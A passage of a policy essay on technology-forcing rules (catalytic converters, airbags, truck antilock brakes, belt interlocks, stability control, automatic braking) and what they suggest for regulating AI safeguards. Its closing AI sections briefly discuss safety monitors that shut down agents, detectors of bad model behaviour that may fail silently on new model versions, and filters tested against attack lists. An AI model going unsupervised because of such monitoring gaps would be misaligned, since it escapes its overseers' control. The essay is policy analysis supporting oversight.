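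Work on catalytic converters had begun before Congress set its deadline. Chemical companies already made catalysts for mining machinery, and in 1957 the carmakers' own research group had called converters the most promising way to remove hydrocarbons from exhaust. Dexter (1979), in *Case Study of the Innovation Process*, a report for the US Transportation Department, adds that California certified four devices in 1964, three of them catalytic converters, and that the carmakers used none of the four.

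Lead in petrol was one of the main obstacles. Oil companies added it to stop engines knocking, but it ruined the catalyst. At government hearings in 1972, Engelhard, a catalyst maker, said its converter had met the 1975 limits for 25,000 miles and would probably last the full 50,000. Ford, its partner in the work, replied that Engelhard had used lead-free petrol and a special oil, neither of which drivers could buy in 1975.

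No carmaker could solve that problem alone. *Policy Evolution Under the Clean Air Act* describes how the EPA solved much of it by requiring unleaded petrol in new cars with converters. Johnson writes that the change took negotiation between the government, the oil companies and the carmakers, and that none of them liked the result.

Five companies asked for an extra year to meet the deadline, and in 1973, after a court ruling, the EPA agreed and set weaker interim limits for 1975. Time reported that Ralph Nader called this "capitulation" to the industry, while GM's chairman was "dismayed" that the limits were still so strict.

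The interim limits for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide were about half the previous ones, strict enough to change how manufacturers built cars. No 1974 model had a converter, but about 81% of 1975 models had one that treated those two pollutants, according to the National Research Council. The rest met the limits in other ways, as a performance standard allows. Honda redesigned its engine, and Chrysler controlled the fuel mixture electronically on some cars until stricter limits led it to install converters in 1977.

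### The three-way converter

The first converters did not reduce nitrogen oxides, which form when an engine burns fuel at very high temperatures. Engineers could reduce them by cooling the combustion, but this tended to leave more fuel unburned. A three-way converter reduces nitrogen oxides, unburned fuel and carbon monoxide at once. It works well only if the engine takes in about 14.7 times as much air as fuel by weight, so the car also needs an oxygen sensor in the exhaust and electronics that keep adjusting the mixture.

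In early 1975 GM's vice president for environmental affairs called this "a theoretical possibility", but Volvo was selling it in California by late 1976. Dexter explains that rising wages in Sweden and a strong krona were hurting Volvo and Saab in America, and that both companies hoped better technology would protect their sales. Catalyst makers had developed the core of the system. Dexter thinks that without foreign carmakers, perhaps nobody would have shown that the system could be mass-produced, and Congress might have weakened the limits.

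In 1977 Congress delayed the original hydrocarbon limit until 1980 and the carbon monoxide limit until 1981, and relaxed the nitrogen oxide limit from 0.4 to 1.0. By then a Volvo had already passed an official test at the original limits, including 0.4. But this was only one make, with a four-cylinder engine, and the system was not yet ready for the six- and eight-cylinder cars that most Americans drove. The 0.4 limit first applied to 1994 models, 18 years late.

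Even in 1981, the EPA let about a third of petrol cars emit up to twice the carbon monoxide limit for two years. But 69% of that year's new cars had three-way converters or fuel injection, and the remaining 31% had the older type of converter. Johnson also credits emissions rules with much of the move to computer-controlled engines, which nobody had planned in 1970 and which made cars more reliable.

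### Forecasts and costs

Cars became more expensive to build each time the limits tightened sharply. University of California, Davis, researchers put the increase at $300 to $500 a car in 1975 and again around 1981, in an article in Access Magazine. Estimates collected by Chen and colleagues put the cost of the equipment at roughly $875 to $1,350 per car by 1981, in 2002 dollars. Costs then fell slightly while the limits stayed the same.

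Companies had predicted far worse. Chrysler warned in a full-page 1973 advertisement that the rules could add up to $1,300 to the cost of owning and driving a car, and the oil company Mobil called them "The $66 billion mistake". A GM vice president testified in the early 1970s that a general switch to converters on 1975 models might bring "complete stoppage" of production, according to the Cry Wolf Project, a site that collects failed industry predictions. He presented this as a possibility while asking for a delay.

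These warnings concerned the original limits, so the results under the interim limits are not a fair test of the warnings. The converter did make the interim limits less expensive for buyers, because it let carmakers drop some of the earlier engine adjustments that wasted fuel. Two studies that Chen and colleagues cite put the buyer's net saving at $65 and $310.

The EPA later compared cost forecasts with actual costs. Its own forecasts had usually been within 20% of the result, while the carmakers' ranged from 50% too low to 140% too high. However, the agency was judging its own forecasts, and the actual costs are estimates because companies keep the real figures secret. Some of the carmakers' forecasts were too low, which is some evidence that they didn't always exaggerate on purpose.

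### Seventeen years of airbag deadlines

By 1970 most American cars had seat belts, but only 25% to 30% of motorists were known to wear them. NHTSA therefore wanted a restraint that worked without any action by the occupant. Its performance standard required cars to protect a dummy 5 feet 9 inches tall from certain injuries in a crash into a barrier at up to 30 miles an hour. Public statements by Transportation Secretary John Volpe left the industry in little doubt that he meant airbags.

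GM took the rule seriously at first. It tested airbags in 1,000 Chevrolets in 1973, ordered 100,000 sets of crash sensors and offered airbags as an option on some 1974 models. It had sold only about 10,000 by 1976, even though choosing the airbag spared buyers an unpopular device that stopped the car from starting until people buckled up. GM dropped the option for 1977 and joined the other carmakers in opposing the rule.

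The sales figure is decent evidence that few Americans in the mid-1970s would pay extra for an airbag, but a poor guide to what a mandate would have cost, because equipment made in small numbers is expensive. Ford had a similar experience later, losing money on the roughly 13,000 airbags it sold on two 1987 and 1988 models at $1,233 each in 2002 dollars. By 2000, with production in the hundreds of thousands, a driver's airbag for a Ford Taurus cost about $190 to make. Researchers writing in Access Magazine suggest doubling that to estimate the retail price. Estimates during the 1970s and early 1980s had ranged from $200 to $2,000, with carmakers' estimates averaging about 2.5 times those of regulators and insurers.

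Meanwhile the deadline kept moving. NHTSA first proposed January 1973, then settled on July. In 1972 it postponed the requirement for full front-seat protection to cars built after August 1975, according to a case brief, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers' Association v. State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co*. A later version of the rule covered all new cars from September 1983 and allowed automatic seat belts as an alternative to airbags. In 1979 a federal appeals court heard two opposite challenges to that version (Wright, 1979). One group said that the evidence was too weak and that the Transportation Secretary had ignored how the public would react. The other said the phase-in was too slow.

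The Reagan administration cancelled the requirement in 1981, before it took effect, and said it would encourage people to wear seat belts instead. Insurers sued, and in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court found the cancellation "arbitrary and capricious". It held that an agency must justify scrapping a safety standard as well as it would have to justify introducing one, and that NHTSA had not done so. The Court told NHTSA to reconsider and either keep the standard or amend it in a way the agency's own analysis supported, but it did not order anyone to install airbags.

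In 1984 the government brought the rule back. It covered 10% of each carmaker's 1987 models, 25% of 1988 models, 40% of 1989 models and every car from 1990, 17 model years after the original deadline. Chrysler made driver airbags standard on all its American-built cars in 1988, and Ford began installing them in 1989.

Lee and colleagues cite a 1989 book in which John Graham argued that airbags had returned because buyers had started to pay for safety. But carmakers also had to install some kind of automatic protection during those years, so the effect of demand is hard to separate from that of the rule. Demand later grew, and by the early 1990s buyers wanted more airbags than the rules required. A 1991 law then made airbags compulsory in all cars built from September 1997, so automatic belts alone would no longer be enough.

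### Who could grant a delay

In *Experiments in technology forcing*, the economists Gerard and Lave (2007) argue that politics and procedure, rather than the complexity or cost of the two technologies, explain why converters arrived on time and airbags did not. As Lee and colleagues summarise the argument, the EPA had more credibility because it needed an act of Congress to postpone its deadline, whereas NHTSA could postpone its own. Carmakers therefore had more to gain from fighting NHTSA.

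Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* notes that the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could suspend the exhaust limits for one year if companies could not meet them. He had little other discretion, and in the EPA's *Decision of the Administrator* (1973) he stressed how narrow his authority over the limits was.

Credibility also seems to have varied between companies. GM and Ford invested heavily in exhaust controls. Chrysler spent only 10% to 16% as much on emissions research as they did, and Chen and colleagues report suspicions that it was stalling. It was the smallest of the three and had less money, which could explain some of the gap. *Regulator credibility* quotes Kohler, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2008), who report Gerard and Lave's 2005 suggestion that Chrysler may have doubted that regulators would enforce the law, because Congress had left the EPA so few options.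 A fine of $10,000 a car would have ruined the company and put its employees out of work, and Chrysler may have guessed that no government would impose it.

The main difficulty for Gerard and Lave is that the exhaust deadline was not firm either. Congress and the EPA between them postponed the original limits by five or six years. I think the more important difference is that a weaker exhaust limit stayed in force during each delay, while delays to the restraint rule let carmakers go on selling cars that relied on ordinary belts. From 1975, the weaker exhaust limit was strict enough that most carmakers chose converters.

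### Whether airbags were simply harder

Lee and colleagues object that Gerard and Lave treat technology as a "black box". A device that a carmaker has put in some of its cars may not be ready for all of them, especially if carmakers and parts suppliers have to develop it together.

This has some merit. A converter needed no major change to the engine or transmission. An airbag had to detect a crash and inflate within a fraction of a second without hurting the occupant, and concern about people sitting out of position was one reason GM and Ford dropped their early versions. The EPA could also measure success by collecting exhaust and weighing what was in it, while NHTSA had to rely on the crash-test dummy whose loose specification had led a court to send the rule back in 1972.

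But airbags went on sale in America before converters did. GM had sold 10,000 cars with airbags by 1976, so difficult engineering can explain a delay of a few years, but hardly one that lasted until 1990. Gerard and Lave probably have the better explanation for most of the delay, and Lee and colleagues for the early trouble. Two cases are too few to measure how much each factor contributed.

The experience seems to have changed NHTSA. Mashaw and Harfst write that defeats in court led the agency to shift from making rules towards recalling defective cars. They write that when it returned to rulemaking after 1991, it mostly spread existing technologies instead of forcing new ones. Coglianese told the Senate that the retreat from rulemaking has been exaggerated and that court rulings do not explain the trends well.

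### What the patents measure

Lee and colleagues also tested whether the rules led to more invention. They searched American patents by keyword and technical class, read the results to remove irrelevant ones, and dated each patent by when its application was filed. They found 2,108 patents on emission control and 6,357 on car safety, from the late 1960s to the late 1990s or 2000.

They then used a negative binomial model, a standard method for data that consist of counts. In simplified form, it is

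expected patents = exp(*a* + *b* × log(last year's compliance cost) + *c* × all car patents + year effect).

Compliance cost, the estimated spending on the required equipment, is a proxy for how strict the rules were. The count of all car patents adjusts for years when the whole industry was inventing more. The year effect accounts for anything else specific to a given year.

For safety, *b* was 0.356 and statistically significant, so doubling the compliance cost was associated with about 28% more safety patents a year later. The association was clear for airbags when analyzed separately, but not for seat belts. For emissions, *b* was −0.085 and not significant, so stricter exhaust rules had no detectable effect by this measure.

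That seems backwards, since the exhaust rule is the one that worked. Lee and colleagues attribute it to the 1980s, when Congress set no new exhaust limits. Carmakers still had high compliance costs because every car needed a converter, but they had little reason to invent anything further. A single average over three decades obscures what happened in the 1970s and 1990s. The year effects support this explanation. Emissions patents were unusually numerous in those two decades and peaked a few years before new limits took full effect, when engineers would have been finishing their designs.

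The explanation is plausible, but the model cannot really establish it. The emissions data appear to be 31 yearly totals, and the model fits them with 31 coefficients because almost every year has its own. This leaves almost no data to check the estimated effect of cost. The year effects could also reflect other changes in those years, such as in the price of oil. *Linking induced technological change, and environmental regulation* (Lee, Veloso and Hounshell, 2011), a later paper by the same researchers, combined emissions patents with a detailed history of the rules and again found that carmakers and their suppliers innovated under the forcing standards.

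Patents are a rough measure of invention, because companies keep some inventions secret and a trivial patent counts as much as a brilliant one. They are an even rougher measure of whether a rule succeeded. The study found three times as many safety patents as emissions patents, partly because its safety category included brakes, tyres and anti-theft locks. Yet most drivers had a catalytic converter more than a decade before they had an airbag. Engineers kept inventing restraints that the public could not buy. A mandate may likewise produce many AI safety patents or papers without changing the models people use.

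### Which conditions hold for AI

The exhaust rule had several advantages that a government could look for before it sets a deadline for AI developers.

Engineers already knew the chemistry behind exhaust controls. The National Research Council would set a technology-forcing standard only where an experiment or pilot has already shown the technology to be feasible. Some AI goals meet that test. Developers already run filters and monitors, so a law could give them three years to make the filters miss far fewer dangerous requests. But nobody has shown, even in a laboratory, how to guarantee that a much more capable model will never cause a catastrophe, so that goal does not meet the test.

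The EPA also had a good measuring instrument. AI tests are closer to NHTSA's crash-test dummy, since two competent teams can get different results for the same model. A developer could challenge a strict limit in court on those grounds and might well win. A regulator could more easily defend a limit based on results that outsiders can reproduce, such as how often a filter stops a fixed set of attacks, even if those results cover only part of the danger.

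Outsiders had a reason to contradict the industry, since Engelhard wanted to sell catalysts and Volvo and Saab wanted to sell cars. This mattered more because the 1969 antitrust settlement had banned shared research, leaving what Vinsel calls an "information vacuum", and the EPA had to assess the technology for itself at hearings from 1972 to 1975. An AI regulator could hold similar hearings, and a developer with a better safeguard might be glad to testify that its rivals could do more. Independent safety companies are in a weaker position than Engelhard was, because they lack access to the inside of closed models.

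AI developers may find deadlines easier to meet than carmakers did because they can change their products faster. Ford said in the 1970s that it needed 44 to 60 months to make a significant design change, so the original deadline left it hardly any slack. An AI developer can add a new monitor to a model within weeks of having one that works. But a faster product cycle does not shorten the research needed to produce a working monitor, which may still take years.

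The main weakness of the proposals before Congress is that they do too little to commit the government to a standard. The 1970 law itself set the size of the emissions cut and the deadline, while the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act draft would leave the safety standards largely to officials. The restraint rule was also left to officials, and one administration wrote it, another cancelled it and a court revived it. Officials need some freedom to correct a bad standard, but developers that expect a delay will spend less on meeting the deadline, as Chrysler may have done.

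A law that set a demanding limit for 2029 could set a weaker interim limit for 2027, so that developers would still have to improve their safeguards if Congress postponed the final date. Interim limits work best for harms that add up gradually, like those from exhaust. Halving the number of people who get dangerous advice from a chatbot would be useful even if the law required a 90% cut. If a single accident could kill thousands, partial compliance would be much less reassuring, and a regulator might have to keep the model off the market until the developer met the full limit.

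## What it costs to require a technique too early or in the wrong form

A deadline that companies take seriously can also lead them to put equipment on the road before it works. This happened with American trucks in 1975 under a rule from NHTSA, which was trying without success to get airbags into cars during the same years.

### How a stopping test came to require antilock brakes

When a driver brakes too hard for the road, the wheels lock, or stop turning, and the tyres slide. If the rear wheels of a tractor (the front unit of an articulated truck) lock, the tractor and trailer can fold together like a jackknife. If the front wheels lock, the driver can't steer. An antilock system uses a small computer to sense when a wheel is about to lock, and briefly releases the brake so the tyre grips again.

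Heavy trucks needed about 50% more road than cars to stop from 60 miles an hour, and NHTSA wanted them to stop sooner and in a straight line. The version of Standard 121 it adopted in 1971 required them to stop within 245 feet, staying inside a 12-foot lane and with no wheel locking "more than momentarily". Many trucks could meet the distance only with much stronger brakes, especially at the front, and stronger brakes lock the wheels more easily. Most manufacturers therefore told the agency that they would also need antilock systems.

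In *Paccar, Inc. v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (1978), the Ninth Circuit found "beyond doubt" that the standard required such a device in practice, although the agency said it did not. A performance standard normally leaves the method open, but this one required a combination of two results that only one method could deliver. Carmakers and aircraft makers had more experience with that method than truck makers did.

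General Motors warned the agency in late 1973 that an antilock failure could cause "complete loss of vehicle control". The agency replied that the main suppliers had run their systems for millions of miles with no more faults than other truck equipment.

Officials had a last chance to delay the brake rule in December 1974. Duval (1974), a White House aide, called the equipment "proven technology" in *DOT Truck Brake Regulations*, a memo to President Ford, and advised against any delay. By then, parts suppliers had invested about $250 million and hired 3,000 to 4,000 people to make the equipment. Most truck manufacturers wanted the government to cancel the rule or postpone it indefinitely, but the suppliers wrote in to insist on keeping the planned date. One supplier, Eaton, said a delay would make it think seriously about whether to invest in federal safety equipment again.

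The suppliers had invested in the equipment, as supporters of technology-forcing rules hope companies will. That investment then gave officials a reason to keep the date whether or not the equipment was ready.

### What failed on the road

The rule took effect for new trailers in January 1975 and for new trucks in March. Mass production revealed faults that earlier trials had not. Electrical parts and valves failed, and radio interference could make the antilock malfunction and the brakes fail without warning. Some warning lamps stayed dark when the system had failed, and others flashed all the time, so drivers disconnected them. The bus company Greyhound disconnected the antilock systems on its new buses when they arrived.

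Consolidated Freightways, a trucking company, checked some of its trailers and found that 65% of the antilock devices were malfunctioning. A General Motors spot check found 59%, and a second Consolidated survey, in March 1976, found 48%. These samples were small. A truck whose antilock failed could be less safe than one with the older brakes, because its stronger front brakes could then lock the wheels or pull the truck to one side.

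The agency responded by lengthening the permitted stopping distance in steps, to 293 feet in March 1976, so that manufacturers could use gentler front brakes. It also suspended the rule for buses for a year. In January 1976 the appeals court suspended the rule for trucks too, and the Supreme Court restored it 13 days later. Commercial Motor's *Chaos in USA* reported that manufacturers had begun building trucks without antilock during those 13 days, and that nobody knew whether those trucks would be legal.

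In April 1978 the Ninth Circuit struck down the required stopping distances from 60 miles an hour, which also removed the need for antilock brakes. The judges accepted that trucks needed better brakes, but they called the standard "neither reasonable nor practicable" when it took effect, because the agency had not found out how the equipment behaved in use. The agency had done almost no reliability testing before the deadline and had tested only three vehicles afterwards.

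The agency said it had no reports of road accidents caused by antilock brakes, but this did not satisfy the judges because truck owners often failed to report faults. The judges saw a "strong probability" that many of the new trucks were potentially more dangerous than the old ones. That was a good reason to suspend the rule, though it did not prove that the rule had caused any deaths.

The judges also objected to the test because the friction of a road surface changes with time and use, so a truck that passed on its manufacturer's track might fail on the agency's. Manufacturers could protect themselves only by exceeding the standard by a large margin. The agency had already concluded that such margins were part of the reason some trucks handled badly, so the imprecise test had helped make the trucks less safe.

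### The second antilock rule

American manufacturers stopped developing antilock brakes for heavy vehicles after the ruling. One supplier, A-C Sparkplug, saw its volume fall from about 180,000 units a year to about 500 by 1984, according to NHTSA's *Stability and Control of Medium and Heavy Vehicles During Braking* (1995). That 1995 rule brought the requirement back, starting with new tractors in March 1997 and extending to most other new heavy vehicles with air brakes a year later.

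The agency named five differences between the two periods to show that the new rule met the court's objections.

| | First rule, 1975 | Second rule, 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| State of the technology | New to mass-produced heavy trucks | In everyday use on trucks in America and abroad |
| Reliability in use | Spot checks found 48% to 65% of devices malfunctioning | A large fleet study found the systems reliable |
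| Effect on control | The agency tested three vehicles, after the deadline | Agency tests showed much better stability than without antilock |
| Brakes | Stronger front brakes, hazardous if antilock failed | No need for stronger brakes |
| Compliance tests | Depended on road friction that manufacturers could not hold steady | Practicable, in the agency's view |

The change in the brakes probably did the most to make the second rule safe, because a truck whose antilock system failed now braked like a truck without one.

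The second rule was also more explicitly a technology standard. It required a system that measures how much the wheels are slipping and adjusts the brakes to match, though it left the design open, and it required lamps to warn of malfunctions. NHTSA explained that it could not practicably get the same result from performance tests alone, because it would have needed tests at many speeds and loads, on dry, wet and icy roads. It kept one such test for tractors, which had to stay in their lane through three full-force stops on a slippery curve. By 1995 the agency could require a specific kind of device with some confidence because it had finally checked that such devices worked.

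It did this mainly through the fleet study. From 1988 to 1993, researchers followed 200 tractors and 50 trailers with antilock brakes, and 88 tractors and 35 trailers without them, in ordinary commercial service. They collected maintenance records, fitted recorders to the vehicles and interviewed drivers and mechanics. Clarke, in *Reliability, maintainability and durability of heavy truck ABS systems*, says the tractors came from seventeen fleets in six cities and calls the work a "necessary pre-step" to reconsidering a requirement.

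Over two years, the tractors with antilock brakes covered almost 40 million miles and had 421 antilock problems from normal use. Most needed only an inspection or adjustment, and 290 were warnings for which mechanics found no fault. Nineteen major components failed, within the range of 4 to 20 that the agency had predicted from European experience. Only one problem weakened a truck's ordinary brakes. The antilock systems added less than 1% to a tractor's maintenance costs.

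But the results depended on maintenance. When the study ended, antilock still worked on 97% of the test tractors in the 13 fleets that kept maintaining it. In three fleets that had stopped, two-thirds of the systems no longer worked. The American Trucking Associations said that one of its members had needed 6 to 13 times as many repairs as the study suggested, and UPS said that 40% of a sample of its new antilock trucks had arrived with the warning lamp lit. The agency thought they were probably counting minor adjustments. NHTSA (1995) noted in its reply that by December 1995 the truckers and manufacturers who had petitioned for changes generally agreed with the requirement itself.

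The second rule took effect 22 years after the first and nearly 19 years after the court struck the first one down. The failed rule caused only part of that delay. Western Europe had not yet required antilock brakes in 1987, and only about 5% of its trucks had them. European countries began requiring them on new models of the heaviest trucks in October 1991. If the United States would otherwise have acted at about the same time, the failed rule delayed it by five or six years. But the United States might have acted earlier, since its suppliers had already built an industry for the first rule and then lost it.

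Those years also mattered less than officials in 1974 would have expected. The Transportation Secretary had told Ford that the new brakes would eventually cut the cost of large-truck accidents by 20% to 30%. *The Effectiveness of ABS in Heavy Truck Tractors and Trailers* (Allen, 2010) used crash records from seven states to compare tractors built before and after the second rule. Antilock brakes on the tractor reduced all crashes by about 3%. Jackknifing fell sharply, but the 2% drop in fatal crashes was not statistically significant.

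Allen notes the true effect may be larger, because some of the older tractors had antilock brakes and some of the newer systems may not have been working. Even a 3% reduction in crashes, with antilock brakes on every tractor, would have prevented roughly 5,000 of the 168,000 tractor-trailer crashes in 1992.

### The belt interlock

A technique can work and still be required in a form that people won't accept. By 1972 NHTSA could see that automatic crash protection would be late, and it wanted drivers to wear their belts in the meantime. From August 1973, it required new cars without automatic protection to have an interlock that stopped the car from starting until the people in front had fastened their belts.

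The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) found only one agency-funded study that had tested the seat belt interlock before it was required. In the study's rental cars, drivers wore belts on 23% of trips with no reminder, about 50% with a buzzer and light, and 56% with an interlock. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant. A third of the drivers in each group said they would disconnect the system if it were in their own car.

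Observers in several cities found that 59% of drivers wore seat belts in 1974 models, which had the seat-belt interlock, compared with 28% in 1973 models, which had only a buzzer and light. But many owners disconnected or bypassed the interlock, and belt use fell again.

The public reaction to seat belt interlocks was overwhelmingly hostile. In 1974 Congress barred NHTSA from requiring them, and the agency removed the requirement that October, about 14 months after it took effect (NHTSA, *Technical Approaches to Increase Seat Belt Use*, 2020).

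Congress also barred the agency from requiring any buzzer that lasted more than eight seconds. The agency settled on a signal of four to eight seconds, which had almost no effect on belt use. In a test with rental cars, 13.1% of drivers with the signal wore lap and shoulder belts, compared with 12.8% of those with no reminder. Automotive Fleet reported that overall belt use was about 20% in a later agency survey, down from 25% three years earlier.

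In the same rental-car test, a light that stayed on until the driver buckled up, combined with a sensor that was hard to fool, had proved a better option. But the backlash against the interlock held back milder devices like this for about thirty years. Longer-lasting reminders did not become common until the 2000s, when early versions raised belt use by 3 to 4 percentage points. Congress let the agency require longer signals only in 2012, and the ban on requiring interlocks was still in force in 2020.

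### Airbags and the people missing from the test

The airbag rule had a serious flaw even though the industry and four administrations had argued over it for more than a decade. NHTSA later explained that the 1984 version was meant especially to protect people who did not wear seat belts, at a time when only 12.5% of people wore them. The 30-mile-an-hour crash test used an unbelted dummy the size of an average man.

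An airbag has to inflate very fast and with great force to catch an unbelted man at that speed. Short drivers sit close to the wheel, hard braking can throw unbelted children forward, and rear-facing seats put babies' heads next to the dashboard. All of these people could be within inches of the airbag as it opened, and the test used no dummies to represent them.

NHTSA's *Counts of Frontal Air Bag Related Fatalities and Seriously Injured Persons* (2009) lists 296 confirmed deaths up to 1 January 2009: 191 children, 92 adult drivers and 13 adult passengers. One of the children was a five-month-old baby, properly strapped into a rear-facing seat, in a crash that changed the car's speed by less than 10 miles an hour.

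The agency estimated that airbags had saved 28,244 lives by the same date, or about 95 for each person they killed. The ratio was lower on the passenger side, at about 26 to one, and almost all the people killed there were children. It had been worse in the early years. In November 1996 NHTSA estimated that airbags had saved 164 passengers, and it had already found 31 crashes in which a passenger airbag killed a child.

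Many of these deaths could have been prevented without changing the airbag. More than 80% of the victims were unbelted or improperly restrained, according to NHTSA's *Special Crash Investigations*. The agency had warned parents about child seats and airbags in 1991, and it began a much larger campaign in 1996. The share of parents who thought it safe for children aged eight or under to ride in front of an airbag fell from 78% in 1996 to 18% in 2002.

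The agency also changed the test. It first let carmakers use a sled test instead of crashing a car into a barrier, so they could fit less powerful airbags to 1998 and 1999 models. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* (2000) then restored a barrier test and added new dummies, including ones representing children and a short woman. The NTSB, the federal accident investigator, welcomed the rule and noted that some of the new tests covered people sitting too close to the airbag. Confirmed deaths from airbags fell from 52 in 1997 to one in 2008, though the change in where children sat must account for part of that drop.

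Public Citizen, a consumer group, blamed the carmakers' designs for the deaths and said that Honda's airbags had never killed anyone. If that is right, the old test did not force anyone to build a dangerous airbag. But it also did not screen out designs that would kill a child, so carmakers had to find the danger themselves.

### Scrubbers for clean coal

The 1977 rule for coal plants hurt nobody, but it gave engineers little reason to do better than it required. A power plant can reduce its sulphur dioxide by burning coal with less sulphur or by installing a scrubber, which washes the gas out of the exhaust. *Engineering the Environment* (Lee, 2013), a history of the Environmental Protection Agency's first decade, describes how the agency's engineers helped demonstrate scrubbers during the 1970s. Congress then required new coal plants to remove a percentage of their sulphur dioxide however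 clean their coal was, so in effect every new plant needed a scrubber.

In 1990 Congress instead capped total emissions from power plants and let the plants trade permits, starting in 1995. Many economists expected trading to encourage more invention than the old rules had.

Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell (2005), in *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation*, found little support for this in the patents. Inventors had patented heavily under the older rules, and trading did not lead to a new surge. Popp (2003), in *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990*, found too that scrubber patents had peaked before trading began, but he also examined how the inventions affected the plants that used them. Under the older rules, which typically required 90% removal, new inventions made scrubbers cheaper to run but did not make them remove more. After 1990, inventions improved removal as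 well, because a plant that cut its emissions further could sell the permits it no longer needed.

The two studies are compatible. The scrubber requirement did not stop invention, but it directed inventors towards meeting a fixed target more cheaply.

### Five costs of an early error

A required technique can injure people directly, as airbags did. Suppose a law required developers to run a monitor that shuts down an AI agent as soon as it detects suspicious behaviour. A false alarm might stop an agent halfway through moving a hospital's prescriptions to a new computer system, and some patients could then get the wrong drugs. Trucks covered by the 1995 brake rule keep their ordinary brakes if the antilock system fails. A monitor could similarly provide a fallback by passing the task to a person instead of cutting it off.

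False assurance is harder to notice, because a monitor that has stopped working looks much like one that has nothing to report. A detector that reads a model's internal computations might perform well on the model its inventors studied but miss nearly everything in the next version. A company that took the lack of alerts as a sign of safety might then let the new model work on its servers unsupervised. Truck drivers had a warning lamp, but it was unreliable. An AI developer could get a better warning by periodically testing the detector on known examples of bad behaviour.

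A rule can also freeze a design, or at least the level of performance engineers aim for. If a law required filters to stop 90% of a published list of attacks, developers would have a commercial reason to make such a filter cheaper and faster, but much less reason to build one that stops 99% or that stops attacks not on the list.

Public backlash can end the use of a technique that works. A compulsory filter that blocked discussion of drug doses might prevent some overdoses, but it would also keep dosing information from nurses, carers and parents with a sick child. An angry legislature might then forbid regulators to require any filters, including those that block advice on pathogens, which hardly any ordinary user would notice. Researchers could reveal the problem in a trial beforehand by asking people whether they would switch the filter off, but officials would need to take the answers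 more seriously than NHTSA took the evidence from rental-car drivers.

Finally, requiring a technique too early or in the wrong form can delay the better version. If a court struck down a requirement to monitor models' internal computations, developers might close the research teams they had kept only because of the requirement, and regulators might hesitate for years before trying again. The early rule is responsible for the delay only if developers or regulators would otherwise have adopted the better version sooner, and Europe's slow uptake of antilock brakes shows that this is not certain. Some of the delay is also avoidable. The court told NHTSA in 1978 that it needed better evidence from trucks in use, but the agency did not begin its fleet study until 1988. An AI regulator that lost a similar case could start trials at once.

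## What it costs to wait: stability control and automatic braking

American suppliers stopped developing antilock brakes for trucks after 1978, but carmakers kept using antilock technology and later built electronic stability control (ESC) on it. ESC compares where the driver is steering with where the car is going. If the car starts to slide, a computer brakes individual wheels to bring it back into line. ESC is especially effective at preventing rollovers, according to *Life-saving benefits of ESC continue to accrue* (2016), from IIHS, a research institute that insurers fund.

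Automakers voluntarily added stability control and automatic braking to many new American cars before a rule required them, so the two technologies give some idea of what a government gains and loses by waiting.

### Stability control

NHTSA published its first statistical study of stability control in 2004 and another in 2007. Both found that the technology significantly reduced fatal rollovers and fatal crashes into fixed objects. In April 2007 the agency issued a rule requiring it in new cars and light trucks. The agency phased in the requirement over the 2009 to 2011 model years and applied it to every new vehicle from 2012.

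Voluntary adoption helped produce this evidence. Carmakers put the system on some models and left it off others, which gave researchers two groups to compare. Even after the rule took full effect, so many older cars were still in use that NHTSA could use crashes from 2013 to 2015 to compare similar vehicles with and without the system.

The Crash Report, an anonymous website, cites IIHS research in which stability control cut fatal single-vehicle crashes by 49% for SUVs and 33% for cars. It also cites an NHTSA forecast that the system would save 5,300 to 9,600 lives a year once every vehicle had it. The site says that about 29% of vehicles on the road had stability control in 2007, but this is more plausible as a share of new vehicles. NHTSA's *Estimating Lives Saved Annually by Electronic Stability Control* (2011) put the lives saved in 2007 at 487, less than a tenth of the low end of the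 forecast. The number would probably have been much higher if nearly a third of all vehicles already had the system.

The number of lives saved rose to 684 in 2009, early in the phase-in. NHTSA's *Estimating Lives Saved by Electronic Stability Control, 2011–2015* (2017) estimates 896 lives saved in 2011, 1,949 in 2015, and more than 7,000 over those five years.

An earlier rule would probably have saved more people. If a rule issued in 2005 had put the yearly number of lives saved two years ahead, so that 2009 matched the actual figure for 2011, stability control would have saved about 2,200 more lives from 2009 to 2013. That estimate is probably too high, because carmakers were already adding the system by choice and an earlier rule would have sped up only part of the increase. The agency would also have had to rely on its 2004 study, which it called preliminary. The 2007 rule was perhaps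 a little late, but it required a technique that the agency had studied in real crashes and that carmakers already knew how to build.

The Crash Report is much harsher, estimating about 40,000 excess deaths in the 17 years the system took to reach nearly every car. But that estimate compares what happened with a world in which every car had stability control immediately. The average American car is 12.6 years old, so no rule for new cars could have come close to achieving that.

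### The 2016 pledge

Automatic emergency braking uses sensors to detect an imminent crash and applies the brakes if the driver has not. In 2016 IIHS and NHTSA persuaded 20 carmakers to promise that each would install it on at least 95% of its vehicles with a fully loaded weight of up to 8,500 pounds by 2023, and on 95% of those up to 10,000 pounds by 2026.

The carmakers kept their promise. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) says that all 20 met the target for lighter vehicles several years ago. Only five of them sell heavier vehicles covered by the commitment in America, and Stellantis was the last to meet the target for those, with the vehicles it built in the year ending in August 2026.

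The pledge required little of the systems. They had to slow a car by at least 10 miles an hour in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 miles an hour, or by at least 5 in both. A car that slowed from 25 to 15 could pass and still hit the car in front. The braking would help, because the car would lose 64% of its kinetic energy before the collision. But the pledge did not require any system to prevent a crash at highway speed or to detect a pedestrian.

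IIHS argues that the pledge got automatic braking into cars years before a rule will. David Harkey, its president, says the companies deserve credit for doing more than they promised "before the federal regulations kick in". The pledge's 2023 target for lighter vehicles came six years before the federal rule's original deadline. But the rule requires far better systems, so the six-year gap doesn't show how long a rule with the pledge's modest standard would have taken.

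NHTSA finished its braking rule about two and a half years after Congress ordered it, and stability control reached every new vehicle about four and a half years after its final rule. Adding those periods gives a rough estimate of seven years, so a modest braking rule begun in 2016 would have taken full effect in about 2023, the same year as the pledge's first target. A lawsuit or a change of government could easily have delayed it. The pledge was therefore probably faster than a rule would have been, but perhaps not by many years.

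### What ratings added

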